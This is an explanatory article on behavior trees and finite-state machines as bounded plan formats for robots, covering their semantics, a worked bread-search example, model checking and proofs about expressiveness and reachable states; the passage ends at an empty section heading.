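# Behavior trees and finite-state machines as bounded plan formats for robots and agents

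## What behavior trees and finite-state machines are and how they run

Behavior trees and finite-state machines are two formats for specifying what a robot, game character or software agent should do next. A finite-state machine has a fixed set of states, each tied to an action, and rules for moving between states as inputs arrive. The leaves of a behavior tree are actions and tests, and a program evaluates the tree from its root at short intervals to choose the current action. Both formats are used for high-level decisions, such as whether a robot should fetch a cup or recharge, while other software handles low-level control, such as turning the wheels.

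Theorists of computation defined finite-state machines in the 1950s, and these became the standard way to organize task switching (Colledanchise and Ögren, 2017, *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*). Game programmers found that large state machines scaled poorly and were hard to extend or reuse, and in the 2000s they developed behavior trees. It is unclear who had the idea first, because much of it spread through blog posts and conference talks. *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Iovino, Scukins and colleagues, 2020) highlights the work of Michael Mateas and Andrew Stern and that of Damian Isla, known for the game Halo 2. Roboticists adopted the format in the 2010s. The navigation software of ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, a widely used framework for robot software, now encodes robot behaviors as trees.

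In requirements engineering, "behavior tree" refers to an unrelated notation, a diagram that turns the written requirements for a large system into a formal model. Geoff Dromey developed it from about 2001. Keyword searches return papers on both kinds of behavior tree. Iovino and colleagues started their survey with 297 papers and had 166 left after removing the requirements literature, dead links and duplicates.

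### A plan that another program reads

In both formats the plan is data, stored in a file or in memory, and a separate program, the interpreter, reads it and carries it out. The interpreter stays the same from task to task. BehaviorTree.CPP, a C++ library, has an XML format for its trees, and *Behavior Trees in Action* (2020) reconstructs the language's grammar from that format. Intrinsic, a robotics software company, represents a sequence node as a protocol-buffer message, a typed record that programs in several languages can read.

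A plan in either format specifies how skills are coordinated and little else. Ghzouli, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Behavior Trees and State Machines in Robotics Applications*, examined five libraries for the two formats and found that in all of them the model coordinates skills and lower-level components implement them. A leaf labelled "grasp", for example, is a name with perhaps a parameter or two, and the code that closes the gripper is in a lower-level component.

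A format this narrow is useful because another program can examine the plan before it runs. For example, it can check whether the plan could ever drive the robot with the arm extended. No algorithm can answer every question of this kind for arbitrary programs in a general-purpose language. But if each of a plan's variables has finitely many values, a program can in principle always find the answer by listing every reachable state and checking each one. A reachable state is a combination of control position and variable values that some run of the system can arrive at. The small plan worked through below has five reachable states.

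### The finite-state machine

Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2021), in *An expressiveness hierarchy of Behavior Trees and related architectures*, use the version known as a Moore machine. It has six parts, (Q, q₀, Σ, A, δ, ℓ):

- Q, a finite set of states
- q₀, the state in which the machine starts
- Σ, a finite set of inputs
- A, a finite set of actions
- δ : Σ × Q → Q, the transition function, which gives the next state for each input and current state
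- ℓ : Q → A, the output function, which gives the action that belongs to each state

The machine starts in state q₀ and performs the action ℓ(q₀). When an input x arrives while the machine is in state q, the machine moves to δ(x, q). It keeps following transitions triggered by x until it reaches a state where x triggers none, then performs that state's action until the next input.

The inputs are yes-or-no propositions, such as "door open" or "the grasp failed", that perception software derives from raw sensor readings. If K is the finite set of propositions, then the set of possible inputs Σ is 2^K, which contains every combination of true and false, so three propositions make eight possible inputs. The machine's only memory is its current state, so past inputs influence it only through that state.

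Larger designs often use hierarchical machines, also known as statecharts, in which a state can contain a machine of its own.

### The behavior tree

An interpreter runs a behavior tree by sending a signal, called a tick, to the root at a given frequency, and the nodes pass it down. Each tick evaluates the tree once. Every node that receives the tick returns success, failure or running to its parent. Unlike a finite-state machine, a behavior tree does not explicitly mark its current state.

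Leaf nodes, which have no children, are either conditions or actions. A condition tests a proposition and immediately returns success or failure. An action does something in the world and returns running until it finishes or proves impossible. All other nodes are control nodes, which decide where the tick goes next.

| Node | Success | Failure | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | the proposition is true | the proposition is false | never |
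| Action | the action is complete | the action cannot be completed | the action is under way |
| Sequence | every child succeeds | a child fails | a child is running |
| Fallback | a child succeeds | every child fails | a child is running |
| Parallel | at least M of its N children succeed | more than N − M children fail | in all other cases |
| Decorator | by its own rule | by its own rule | by its own rule |

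A sequence node ticks its children from left to right, stops at the first one that does not succeed, and returns that child's status. It suits steps that depend on each other. A fallback node, which some libraries call a selector, stops at the first child that does not fail and returns that child's status. It suits alternative ways to reach the same goal, with the preferred one on the left.

A parallel node ticks all its children and compares the count of their results with a threshold M that the designer sets. Ghzouli and colleagues call the name a misnomer, and published descriptions differ on whether the children run at the same time. The *Composites* documentation for the Python library py-trees describes its parallelism as "merely conceptual" because the library ticks the children one after another in a single thread.

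A decorator has one child and changes either the status the child returns or the flow of ticks to it. An inverter swaps success and failure. A time-limit decorator lets its child run for T seconds and then returns failure if the child is still running.

A node executes only while it receives ticks, so when the tree switches to another action, something has to stop the old one. Stopping can take some care. *On the Implementation of Behavior Trees in Robotics* (Colledanchise and Natale, 2021) gives the example of a two-legged robot that must get both feet on the ground before it abandons a walk. *Execution Semantics of Behavior Trees in Robotics Applications* (Ghiorzi, Henkel and colleagues, 2025) writes out each node type as Java code because existing libraries are inconsistent, but it has to assume that halting finishes within a tick period. It also acknowledges a gap in its own rules. A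 control node ticks the new child before halting the old one, so two actions may briefly run at the same time.

Plain sequence and fallback nodes start again from their leftmost child on every tick, which lets behavior trees react quickly. Colledanchise and Ögren describe a robot that is carrying a ball to a bin when somebody takes the ball and puts it on the floor. On the next tick the condition "ball close" fails, so the ticks no longer reach "approach bin" and the robot goes after the ball again, even though the designer wrote no rule for losing the ball on the way to the bin.

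Memory nodes are used when starting over is undesirable. A memory node records which children have finished and does not tick them again until a reset, which usually comes when the node itself returns success or failure. The same diagram can behave differently in different libraries because "Sequence" does not always mean the same kind of node. In Colledanchise and Ögren's textbook, it means the kind without memory. In BehaviorTree.CPP, the class of that name has memory, so if a child returns running, the node will not tick the earlier children again (Faconti, 2025, *sequence_node.h File Reference*). In py-trees, memory is an argument that the programmer sets on each node.

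Nodes often need to share information, such as where a search found an object. They usually do this through a blackboard, a set of shared variables that the nodes can read and write. *Formalizing Stateful Behavior Trees* (Serbinowska, Robinette and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a five-node tree that keeps a number x on the blackboard. On each tick, the tree halves x if it is even and otherwise replaces it with 3x + 1. Two ticks take x from 6 to 3 and then to 10, so the tree does different things on successive ticks even though the outside world has not changed. Colledanchise and Natale warn that in large trees, two subtrees may use the same blackboard entry and overwrite each other's values in ways that are difficult to trace.

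### One task in both formats

The instruction "search the pantry, then the fridge, for bread; if you find it, pick it up" can be written as the following behavior tree with memory nodes.

```
Sequence with memory (root)
├── Fallback with memory
│   ├── Search pantry     (action)
│   └── Search fridge     (action)
└── Pick up bread         (action)
```

Each search returns success if it finds bread and failure if it has looked through the whole place without finding any. Suppose the bread is in the fridge. The table follows the rules of Ghiorzi and colleagues and shows only four ticks, because a real search would take many more and most of the rows would be identical.

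| Tick | Root sequence | Fallback | Search pantry | Search fridge | Pick up bread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | running | running | running | not ticked | not ticked |
| 2 | running | running | failure | running | not ticked |
| 3 | running | success | not ticked | success | running |
| 4 | success | not ticked | not ticked | not ticked | success |

On the first tick, the root ticks the fallback, which ticks the pantry search. The search returns "running", and the fallback and root return it in turn. On the second tick, the pantry search fails, and the fallback moves on to the fridge search within the same tick. On the third tick, the fallback uses its record to resume at the fridge search. The search succeeds, so the fallback succeeds and clears its record, and the root moves on to "Pick up bread". On the fourth tick, the root goes straight to "Pick up bread", which succeeds and completes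 the plan. If the fridge had also been empty, the fallback and the root would have failed on the third tick, and the root would never have ticked "Pick up bread".

The plan would fail if the fallback had no memory. On the third tick, the fallback would start from the left again. The pantry search, with no stored result, would start over and return running, and the fallback would halt the fridge search. The robot would alternate between the two, searching the fridge for only one tick per round. Iovino and colleagues report the same problem in a vehicle that follows waypoints: as soon as it leaves the first waypoint for the second, the check that it has reached the first fails again. A memory node, a decorator that keeps returning success after the first success, or a flag on the blackboard fixes this. Biggar and colleagues prove that trees without any memory can express fewer behaviors than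 state machines, so some form of memory is necessary.

This fix has a drawback. If somebody takes the loaf just before the robot grasps it, the root of the bread tree keeps ticking "Pick up bread" until that action fails, whereas the ball-carrying robot would go back to searching.

The tree can be turned into a state machine by making a state for each combination of values it keeps between ticks. It keeps two values, which are the child the root will tick first and the child the fallback will tick first. Each can be 1 or 2, but only three of the four combinations occur. The fallback resets to 1 as soon as it succeeds, so the root and the fallback are never both set to 2. With one more state for a finished run and another for a failed run, the machine has five states.

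| State | Action | Transitions out |
|---|---|---|
| Pantry (start) | search the pantry | bread in pantry → Pick-up; no bread in pantry → Fridge |
| Fridge | search the fridge | bread in fridge → Pick-up; no bread in fridge → Failed |
| Pick-up | pick up the bread | bread in hand → Done; pick-up impossible → Failed |
| Done | stand still | none |
| Failed | stand still | none |

There are seven inputs, the six in the table and "no news". With five states, the transition function δ has 5 × 7 = 35 values, and 29 of them leave the machine in the same state. In the run from the earlier table, the machine goes through Pantry, Fridge, Pick-up and Done. The machine matches the tree only if the interpreter stops ticking once the root has returned success or failure. If it keeps ticking, the tree starts again at the pantry, and the machine needs arrows from Done and Failed back to Pantry.

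Suppose the kitchen gets a cupboard. In the tree, the designer inserts one leaf between the two searches. In the machine, the designer adds a state, redirects the arrow from Pantry and draws two new arrows. Colledanchise and Ögren liken a transition to a "goto" statement, a one-way jump that has to name its destination, and a tick to a function call, which returns to its caller. The difference in editing work is trivial with five states, but it starts to matter when a robot must be able to switch from any activity to any other, because n states then need n(n − 1) transitions.

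### Stating and checking properties

Model checking automates reading such tables. A program takes a formal model of the plan and a property, and checks whether the property holds in every run the model allows. In its simplest form, the program starts from the initial state, adds every state reachable with one input, repeats this for each new state, and stops when it finds no more. If the property fails, the program prints a run that violates it. Serbinowska and colleagues translate behavior trees into state machines and check them with nuXmv, an existing model checker.

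Properties come in two broad kinds. A safety property asserts that something bad never happens, and a finite stretch of a run is enough to refute it. A liveness property asserts that something good eventually happens. Only an endless run can refute that, since in any finite one the good thing might still be to come; in a finite machine such a run shows up as a loop. The usual language for both is linear temporal logic, or LTL, which adds a few operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

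- G p: p holds always, from now on
- F p: p holds eventually, now or at some later step
- X p: p holds at the next step
- p U q: q holds at some point, and p holds until then

A safety property for the bread task is that the robot never tries to pick up bread before a search has found some. Let *found* be a variable that becomes true when a search succeeds and stays true. The property is then G (Pick-up → *found*). The five states and two values of *found* give ten combinations, of which six are reachable. Failed occurs with both values, and each of the other four states occurs with only one. Pick-up occurs only when *found* is true, so the property holds. The similar formula ¬Pick-up U *found* ("no pick-up until found") is false for this plan, because U requires *found* to become true at some point, and the kitchen may have no bread.

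The liveness property F (Done ∨ Failed) means that the run eventually ends, in either success or failure. A model checker rejects this property because the model allows the input to be "no news" forever, which would keep the machine in Pantry forever. The designer can add an assumption that every action eventually ends, but this is a claim about the robot's skills and may be wrong. Alternatively, the designer can put a time-limit decorator over each action, so that an endless search counts as a failure and the plan moves on. The guarantee then depends on the timer and a steady supply of ticks. Neither approach guarantees the stronger property F Done, because there may be no bread.

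The proof of the safety property does not guarantee that the robot has found the right object. *Found* means only that the search action returned success, and Biggar and colleagues state that the inputs to such a plan come from fallible processing and may not match the real world. If the camera software mistakes a cereal box for a loaf, the machine enters Pick-up with *found* true, which satisfies the property even though the robot then picks up the wrong object.

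## Proofs about which behaviors each format can express

The bread plan is easy to check because it has only five states. The limits that make such checks possible also restrict what a plan can do. Biggar and colleagues ranked behavior trees, finite-state machines and two older formats by the behaviors they can express. Trees without memory can express the least, trees with memory nodes can express more, and finite-state machines more still. A tree with a finite blackboard can express as much as a finite-state machine.

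### Choosing from the latest input or from the history

To compare formats that look nothing alike, Biggar and colleagues ignore how a plan is drawn and consider only which action it selects after each possible history of inputs. They call this an action selection mechanism. With Σ and A again standing for the sets of inputs and actions, it is a function

f : Σ* → A

where Σ* is the set of all finite sequences of inputs. When the inputs x₀, x₁ and x₂ arrive in turn, the robot performs f(x₀), then f(x₀, x₁), then f(x₀, x₁, x₂). One format is more expressive than another if it can produce every function that the other can, and some that the other cannot.

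A mechanism is reactive if its action depends only on the latest input, which means that some function r : Σ → A satisfies f(x₀, …, xₙ) = r(xₙ) for every input sequence. Reactive mechanisms can still produce sophisticated behavior. Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2020) point out in *A principled analysis of Behavior Trees and their generalisations* that a perfect chess player could be almost entirely reactive, because the best move depends on the current position, apart from a few rules such as castling and repetition. However, a table listing a move for every position would be too large to write out.

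Whether a plan is reactive also depends on what counts as input. A finite-state machine's next action depends only on the new input and the current state, so every machine would be reactive if the state counted as input. Biggar and colleagues exclude the state because someone watching the robot cannot see it.

### The ranking and its simpler proofs

The two older formats are teleo-reactive programs and decision trees. A teleo-reactive program is an ordered list of rules of the form "if this condition holds, do this action". Its interpreter repeatedly scans the list from the top and performs the action of the first rule that applies. A decision tree selects an action through a series of yes-no questions. Biggar and colleagues call a plan in any of the formats "pure" if it uses only the task's conditions and actions. An "unrestricted" plan can also read and write an auxiliary variable with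 finitely many values, which amounts to a small blackboard.

| Expressiveness | Formats | What the choice of action can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | pure behavior trees, decision trees and teleo-reactive programs | the latest input |
| Middle | behavior trees with memory nodes | the latest input and a record of which children have finished |
| Highest | finite-state machines; behavior trees, decision trees and teleo-reactive programs with a finite variable | the latest input and any of finitely many stored states |

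The formats in the lowest row are equally expressive because each can express every reactive mechanism and nothing else. Given any function r, a designer can write a teleo-reactive program with one rule per input: if the input is y₁, do r(y₁); if it is y₂, do r(y₂); and so on. The same list works as a chain of questions in a decision tree, and a known translation turns a decision tree into a behavior tree. None of the three can do more, since each starts again from its root or first rule at every input. The proof doesn't limit the size of the plan. Ten yes-no propositions give 1,024 inputs and as many rules, so equally expressive formats can differ greatly in convenience.

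A finite-state machine can reproduce any reactive plan. It needs one state per action, and input x takes it from any state to the state for r(x), the action the plan chooses for x. A reactive plan can't reproduce every finite-state machine, because a machine with two states and a one-way transition between them performs its second action forever after the transition, even if the original input comes back. Adding a variable with m values to a machine with n states doesn't let it express more behaviors, because the result can be rewritten as a machine with n × m states.

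The remaining step is to simulate a machine with a tree. Biggar and colleagues adapt a construction from a 2012 paper by Petter Ögren. The designer numbers the machine's states from 1 to n and stores the current one in a variable v. The root is a fallback with n branches. Branch i tests whether v = i and, if so, writes the machine's next state to v and performs the machine's action. Each tick of the tree carries out one step of the machine.

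Some papers describe the two formats as simply equivalent. *Towards An LLM-Driven Unified Conversion Framework for BT and FSM* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls them interconvertible in principle and offers a proof that its method for turning a machine into a tree preserves the machine's behavior. In that proof, each tick starts with the previous action still marked as active. The tree therefore carries information from one tick to the next, which a pure tree cannot do, so the proof does not change the ranking of the formats by expressiveness.

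### What a tree without memory cannot do

Trees with memory can express the behavior "do A until it succeeds, then do B forever", but pure trees cannot. Suppose the first input, x, indicates that A is still running, the second indicates that A has succeeded, and the third is x again. The robot should do A, then B, then B. A pure tree's choice depends only on the current input, so if it selects A for the first input, it must select A again for the third. A tree with memory can avoid this by using a decorator that keeps returning success after its child's first success.

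This limit also explains why the bread search fails without its memory nodes. Suppose the interpreter ticks ten times a second, looking through the pantry takes 30 seconds, and the bread is in the fridge.

| Tick | Search pantry | Search fridge | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–299 | running | not ticked | looks through the pantry |
| 300 | failure | running | leaves for the fridge |
| 301–599 | running, from the beginning | halted | turns back and looks through the pantry again |
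| 600 | failure | running | leaves for the fridge |
| 601 | running, from the beginning | halted | turns back again |

In every 30 seconds the robot spends a tenth of a second heading for the fridge and never gets there. Rearranging the nodes cannot help, because a reactive plan has just one action for each input. During either search the only input is "no news", and the robot has to respond to it by searching the pantry early in the run and the fridge later.

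Biggar and colleagues describe a similar failure in a robot that moves on a grid, sees the five-by-five block of squares around it and has to follow a wall back to its starting point. After going through a passage, the robot sees exactly what it saw before it went in, so it turns round and goes back, and repeats this forever. They say that the example is not a proof, although a formal version is possible. The failure also depends on the choice of skills. The robot gets stuck because its actions are as small as "step forward" and "turn left". If "follow the wall" were a single action, the problem would have to be solved in the code behind that action instead of in the plan.

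More return values do not make up for missing memory either. An ordinary tree has only one return value for failure, whatever the cause. *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (Filippone, Pettinari and Pelliccione, 2026) gives the example of a tree that checks for a thrust failure and performs a recovery action if it finds one. If the recovery fails, the fallback above it receives the same value as when there was no thrust failure, and the mission carries on. The generalised trees that Biggar and colleagues propose allow any fixed number k of return values, each with its own type of control node, so a designer could give a failed recovery its own value. But these trees still choose from the latest input alone, so they remain on the lowest level of the ranking.

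Changing what the robot can observe does help. A robot that chalks each doorway it passes can retrace its route by following the marks, and Biggar and colleagues count this as reactive because anyone can see the marks. The bread robot could leave the pantry door open after searching, and its tree could test whether the door is open before ticking the pantry search. If somebody shut the door, the robot would search the pantry again.

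Biggar and colleagues also allow the robot an internal model of the world, provided that it describes how things are now and not what the robot has done. Such a model can record a door as locked, unlocked or unknown. They admit that this distinction is hard to maintain. In the bread search, a single stored bit could represent either "there is no bread in the pantry", which is a fact about the kitchen, or "the robot has searched the pantry", which is a fact about the past.

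### What memory nodes cannot do

Memory nodes fix the bread search, but Biggar and colleagues prove that trees with memory nodes still cannot reproduce every finite-state machine. The proof also covers trees with the decorator that returns success forever after one success, which they call eternal memory. Their counterexample is a machine with three states, A, B and C, each of which performs the action of the same name.

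| State | If its action succeeds | If its action fails |
|---|---|---|
| A (start) | go to B | stay |
| B | go to C | stay |
| C | go to B | go to A |

Each input lists the statuses of A, B and C in that order, with s for success, f for failure and r for running. The proof excludes the few inputs that would make the machine change state forever, such as those where B and C both succeed, and then applies six inputs.

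| Step | Input | Machine | Action selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (r, r, r) | stays in A | A |
| 2 | (s, r, r) | A has succeeded, so it goes to B | B |
| 3 | (r, s, r) | B has succeeded, so it goes to C | C |
| 4 | (r, f, s) | C has succeeded, so it goes to B and stays there | B |
| 5 | (r, s, r) | B has succeeded, so it goes to C | C |
| 6 | (r, r, f) | C has failed, so it goes to A | A |

Suppose a tree with memory nodes matches the first four steps. At step 4 it selects B, which fails. The failure passes up to the root, and when the root returns failure, all the memory nodes reset. At step 5 the tree starts again from its leftmost leaf. That leaf must be A, because the tree selected A at step 1, when everything was running. A is also running at step 5, so the tree selects A again, whereas the machine selects C.

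Biggar and colleagues handle eternal memory by repeating the six inputs many times. Each eternal-memory decorator can change only once, so after enough rounds none of them changes, and the same argument applies to a later round.

This argument has a gap because it assumes that the tree's only leaves are the three actions. The lowest row of the ranking relies on condition leaves that can test any part of the input, including the status of an action. A tree with such conditions can match all six steps without memory. The only input that occurs twice is (r, s, r), and the machine selects C both times, so a list of five rules, one for each distinct input, gives the right action at every step.

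The theorem survives, because a different sequence for the same machine closes the gap:

| Step | Input | Machine selects | Tree with memory nodes selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (r, r, r) | A | A |
| 2 | (s, r, r) | B | B |
| 3 | (r, f, r) | B | B, and the root returns failure |
| 4 | (r, r, r) | B | A |

The failure at step 3 resets the memory nodes, so at step 4 the tree is back in its initial state. It receives the same input as at step 1 and must select A again, whatever conditions it contains. The proof for eternal memory needs a longer, repeating sequence in which the input (r, r, r) comes once just after A has failed and once just after B has failed. The machine selects A the first time and B the second, but the tree makes the same choice both times once its decorators have stopped changing.

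Memory nodes are thus limited because they lose their records when the root finishes. A machine can stay in state B after B fails and continue from there, but a tree whose root has returned failure starts over. Biggar and colleagues say it is unclear which real tasks need this extra expressiveness. They also leave open whether other additions to behavior trees would make them as expressive as state machines. For example, the theorem does not cover a decorator that turns failure into running, which would keep the root from finishing.

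### The cost in readability

A finite variable gives a tree the full expressiveness of a finite-state machine. Applied to the five-state machine for the bread task, the construction produces this tree, in which each line under the fallback is a sequence:

```
Fallback
├── v = Pantry?    then  update v and act
├── v = Fridge?    then  update v and act
├── v = Pick-up?   then  update v and act
├── v = Done?      then  update v and act
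└── v = Failed?    then  update v and act
```

The five branches could be put in any of 120 orders without changing what the robot does. In the original tree, the order showed that the pantry came before the fridge and both came before picking up the bread. To find out what follows the fridge search in the new tree, a reader has to look inside the update and trace the values of v. Biggar and colleagues call a plan readable if its visible structure corresponds closely to the behavior it produces. By that standard, the tree is less readable than the state machine it copies, whose arrows show what can follow each state. They advise drawing the machine if the task calls for one.

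Programmers had the same argument about "go to" jumps in the 1960s and 1970s. In 1966 Corrado Böhm and Giuseppe Jacopini proved that loops and if-statements can replace every such jump if the program may use extra variables. Two years later Edsger Dijkstra argued in a letter that unrestricted jumps make programs hard to follow. The theorem has a trivial proof, in which one big loop uses a variable to select the next block of the old program, runs that block and updates the variable. The imitation tree works in the same way, with the repeated ticks as the loop. Donald Knuth objected that removing jumps this way also removes the program's structure, and Dijkstra himself advised against mechanical rewriting.

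The extra variables are essential in both cases. Knuth and Robert Floyd proved that some programs cannot be rewritten without jumps unless variables are added, and Kozen and Tseng (2008) make the same point in *The Böhm–Jacopini Theorem Is False, Propositionally*. "Propositionally" means that a program's tests and actions are treated as bare symbols, with no variables available to store its position. Pure behavior trees likewise have only the task's own conditions and actions, and cannot imitate every machine.

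Most real trees fall somewhere between a pure tree and this imitation of a machine, and Biggar and colleagues argue that a tree becomes harder to read as its conditions depend on the past in more complicated ways. If the rule is "if the robot has opened the door, walk through", someone who sees the robot in front of an open door cannot predict what it will do without knowing whether the robot opened it. The rule "if the door is open, walk through" avoids this problem. Similarly, "grasp object" can return success when the robot is holding an object, with no record of whether it performed a grasp. Not every condition can be replaced this way. For example, the current state doesn't show whether the robot has sent a message unless the recipient sends a visible acknowledgement.

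The theorems establish that a format needs stored information to express more than reactive plans. Biggar and colleagues also argue that the resulting plans are hard for people to read, but they base this on the shape of the diagrams, which the theorems don't cover, and did not test any readers. In *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines*, Iovino, Förster and colleagues (2024) found on a robot task that trees become easier to maintain than state machines as the task grows.

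### Keeping memory in a separate component

A designer can also keep the tree pure and store the memory outside it. Biggar and colleagues give the example of a robot that recharges when its battery falls below 10% and otherwise works. With only a pure tree, the robot keeps switching between charging and working while the battery is around 10%. Adding a variable, *recharging*, fixes this. It becomes true when charging starts and false when the battery is full. But the tree does not show when the variable changes, so someone who sees the robot with a half-full battery cannot tell from the tree what it will do next.

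Their preferred design puts a finite-state machine above the tree, with one state for recharging and one for working. The machine enters the recharging state when the battery is low and leaves it when the battery is full, with both conditions labeled on its transitions. The tree runs only in the working state and remains purely reactive. The whole system's behavior still depends on its history, but that memory is now held explicitly in the machine's current state.

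*On modularity in reactive control architectures, with an application to formal verification* (Biggar, Zamani and Shames, 2020) proves a further benefit of keeping the tree pure. If a designer verifies a reactive plan and then replaces one subtree, the change affects the rest of the plan no more widely than replacing a single action would, so the designer can recheck the new part without repeating the whole verification. The paper demonstrates this on the plan for a solar-powered drone. The theorem covers only reactive plans. If a machine above the tree holds the memory, the theorem still applies to the tree, but the machine must be checked separately.

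This arrangement suits tasks with a few long-lasting modes that each require a lot of reacting, such as the recharging robot's. It helps little with the bread search, where the memory concerns the order of the steps. The state machine on top would need separate states for the pantry and the fridge, and each tree beneath it would shrink to a single action. Memory nodes are a reasonable compromise in such cases. Biggar and colleagues accept them if designers use them sparingly, because the diagram at least shows which nodes have memory.

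### What finite memory rules out

Even the most expressive formats in the ranking have only finitely many states, so they cannot count without limit. Suppose a robot takes some number of identical boxes out of a van and must later put the same number back from a large stock. A machine with 100 states cannot distinguish all the numbers from 0 to 100, because there are 101 of them. At least two of these numbers must leave the machine in the same state. It then behaves identically in both cases, so it returns the wrong number of boxes in at least one of them. A machine with more states can count higher, but it still has a limit.

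Nesting causes the same difficulty, and the number of states needed grows faster. Suppose the robot opens crates inside crates, each with a red or a blue lid, and has to close them from the inside out, putting the right color lid on each. Ten crates can have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 color sequences, and the plan needs a separate state for each. Any finite machine therefore has a maximum depth it can handle, though adding enough states can raise that maximum to any fixed number.

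Both tasks become easy with help from outside the plan. If the robot stacks the lids as it removes them, the next lid it needs is always on top, and a plan with very little memory can close any number of crates. The action code behind a leaf can also keep a count or a list. The plan stays finite, but checking the plan alone no longer covers everything the robot's behavior depends on. Another option is to remove the limit on the blackboard. Serbinowska and colleagues show that a tree with unbounded integers is as powerful as a Turing machine, the standard model of a general-purpose computer.

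There is good evidence that robot tasks need some memory, but very little evidence that they need unlimited memory. Filippone and colleagues modeled eleven robot missions from areas such as hospitals, farms and warehouses in four formats, including behavior trees and state machines. Three missions required the robot to interrupt its work, deal with something else and resume where it had stopped, which a reactive plan cannot do in general. Behavior trees and state machines could both meet all nine modeling needs the researchers identified, sometimes with workarounds or special code inside the actions.

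They rated trees above state machines for resuming interrupted work. This reverses the order in the proofs because the rating measures convenience, while the proofs concern what is possible at all. Trees have built-in memory nodes, but a state machine needs extra states to store where it stopped and transitions back to every task it might have interrupted. Six of the 29 experts they surveyed disagreed with the ratings for this need, some because existing libraries already provide extensions for it.

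The study did not look for unbounded counting or nesting, so it cannot show that robots never need them. It also took each mission's basic actions as given, so its models would not show any counting inside those actions. Still, a physical robot can handle only a limited number of objects before its battery runs out, so in principle a finite plan exists for any task that involves such counting or nesting, though it may have too many states for anyone to write down or check.

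## Proofs about when the reachable states are finite

Whether a program can list all of a behavior tree's reachable states depends largely on what the tree may store. Serbinowska and colleagues prove that a tree translates into a finite-state machine if its blackboard and inputs each have finitely many possible values. They also prove that a tree can simulate any Turing machine if its blackboard can hold integers of any size, so no checking method works for all such trees.

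Both results concern "stateful behavior trees", which are modelled together with a blackboard and a changing environment. In the literature, "state" can mean either the robot's memory or the condition of the world around it. The definition of these trees includes both and keeps them separate.

### From a tree to a finite-state machine

The worked example is the five-node tree that keeps a number x on its blackboard. The values of x form a hailstone sequence.

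```
a  Fallback
├── b  Sequence
│   ├── c  Is x even?            (condition)
│   └── d  Replace x by x/2      (action)
└── e  Replace x by 3x + 1       (action)
```

The definition describes the tree at any moment by three things:

- the active node, which is one of the set V of nodes
- the contents of the blackboard, which are one of the set S of possible contents
- the status of every node, which is success, failure, running or "invalid", meaning that the node has not yet returned anything in this tick

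Control moves along one branch at a time, either down to a child or up to the parent. A node records its status on the way up, and a parent can activate a child only after all the children to its left have returned. Once the root has returned, the next step sets every status back to invalid and a new tick begins. With x = 6, the first tick goes like this:

| Step | Active node | Statuses recorded so far | x |
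|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | none | 6 |
| 2 | b | none | 6 |
| 3 | c | none | 6 |
| 4 | b | c success | 6 |
| 5 | d | c success | 6 |
| 6 | b | c, d success | 3 |
| 7 | a | b, c, d success | 3 |
| 8 | a | a, b, c, d success | 3 |

On the second tick, c fails because 3 is odd, so b fails too. The fallback moves on to e, which sets x to 10.

To build the finite-state machine, a program numbers every combination of active node, blackboard contents and statuses, starting from 0, and uses these numbers as the machine's states. If an input can take the tree from one combination to another, the program adds a transition for that input from the first combination's number to the second's. The machine starts in the state where the root is active, the blackboard has its initial contents and every status is invalid. Its runs are then the tree's runs with each combination replaced by its number.

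The proof is short because it only has to show that there are finitely many reachable states. A tree has finitely many nodes, so there are finitely many ways to give each node one of four statuses. The blackboard has finitely many possible contents by assumption. The set of possible inputs must also be finite, because otherwise a state could need infinitely many transitions.

Unlike a Moore machine, this machine can have several next states for the same state and input, which is useful for modeling actions with uncertain outcomes. A model of the pantry search can include separate transitions for success, failure and running, and a model checker follows all three.

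Memory nodes keep records that must survive the reset at the start of each tick. A designer can represent each record as a blackboard variable, which makes S larger.

### Counting the states

The list has |V| × |S| × 4^|V| entries, where |V| is the number of nodes and |S| the number of possible blackboard contents. With five nodes and ten possible blackboard contents, it has 5 × 10 × 1,024 = 51,200 entries.

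The hailstone tree fits these numbers if x can be 1 to 9 or "too large". Suppose that action e writes "too large" whenever its result would exceed 9, and that x then keeps that value because the evenness test fails on it. Very few of the 5,120 combinations of active node and statuses can then occur. For example, node d cannot have a status while c has none, and a condition never returns running. The tick in the table goes through eight combinations. A tick with an odd number also goes through eight, and the two kinds of tick share their first three, so only 13 occur. With ten values of x, at most 130 of the 51,200 possible states can occur.

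The values of x rule out more states, because c never succeeds on an odd number. If x starts at 6, the tree reaches 22 states, as x goes from 6 to 3 to "too large" and stays there. If x may start at any number from 1 to 9, the tree can reach 72 states.

The bread-search tree also has five nodes. Its two memory nodes each store one of two values, so its nominal bound is 5 × 4 × 1,024 = 20,480. The hand-built machine for the same task has five states, largely because it leaves out the steps within a tick.

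Each extra node more than quadruples the bound, and each extra yes-no variable doubles it. A tree with 20 nodes and ten blackboard values has a bound of about 220 trillion. The variables are often harder to handle than the nodes, because the rules for moving through a tree exclude most combinations of statuses but don't limit the values of the variables. Ten independent variables with ten values each have ten billion combinations, and a program that has to visit them all may run out of time or memory even though the number is finite.

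### Removing the limit on x

If x can be any positive integer, S is infinite, but a particular run of the tree may still visit only finitely many states. Starting at 6, x takes the values 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and then repeats 4, 2, 1 forever. The Collatz conjecture is that x eventually reaches 1 from every positive integer, which is written F (x = 1) in linear temporal logic.

Nobody has proved the Collatz conjecture. Barina's *Convergence verification of the Collatz problem* reports a computer search that has confirmed it for every number below 2,075 × 2^60, or about 2^71. Elsenhans describes an algorithm that can test individual numbers with a billion decimal digits. Neither method can prove the conjecture, because infinitely many numbers always remain untested.

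Capping x reduces the question to a finite check, but it also changes the question. With a cap of 9, the starting numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 reach 1, and the other five become "too large". Without the cap, those five also reach 1, but 3, 5 and 6 first climb to 16, and 7 and 9 climb to 52. Raising the cap to 52 would let a checker confirm all nine. But no cap works for all the starting numbers it permits, since any odd number close to the cap exceeds it on the next tick.

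The conjecture shows how hard a question about a five-node tree can be. Someone may still find a proof, so the conjecture does not show that the question is unanswerable. The result about Turing machines is stronger.

### A tree that simulates a Turing machine

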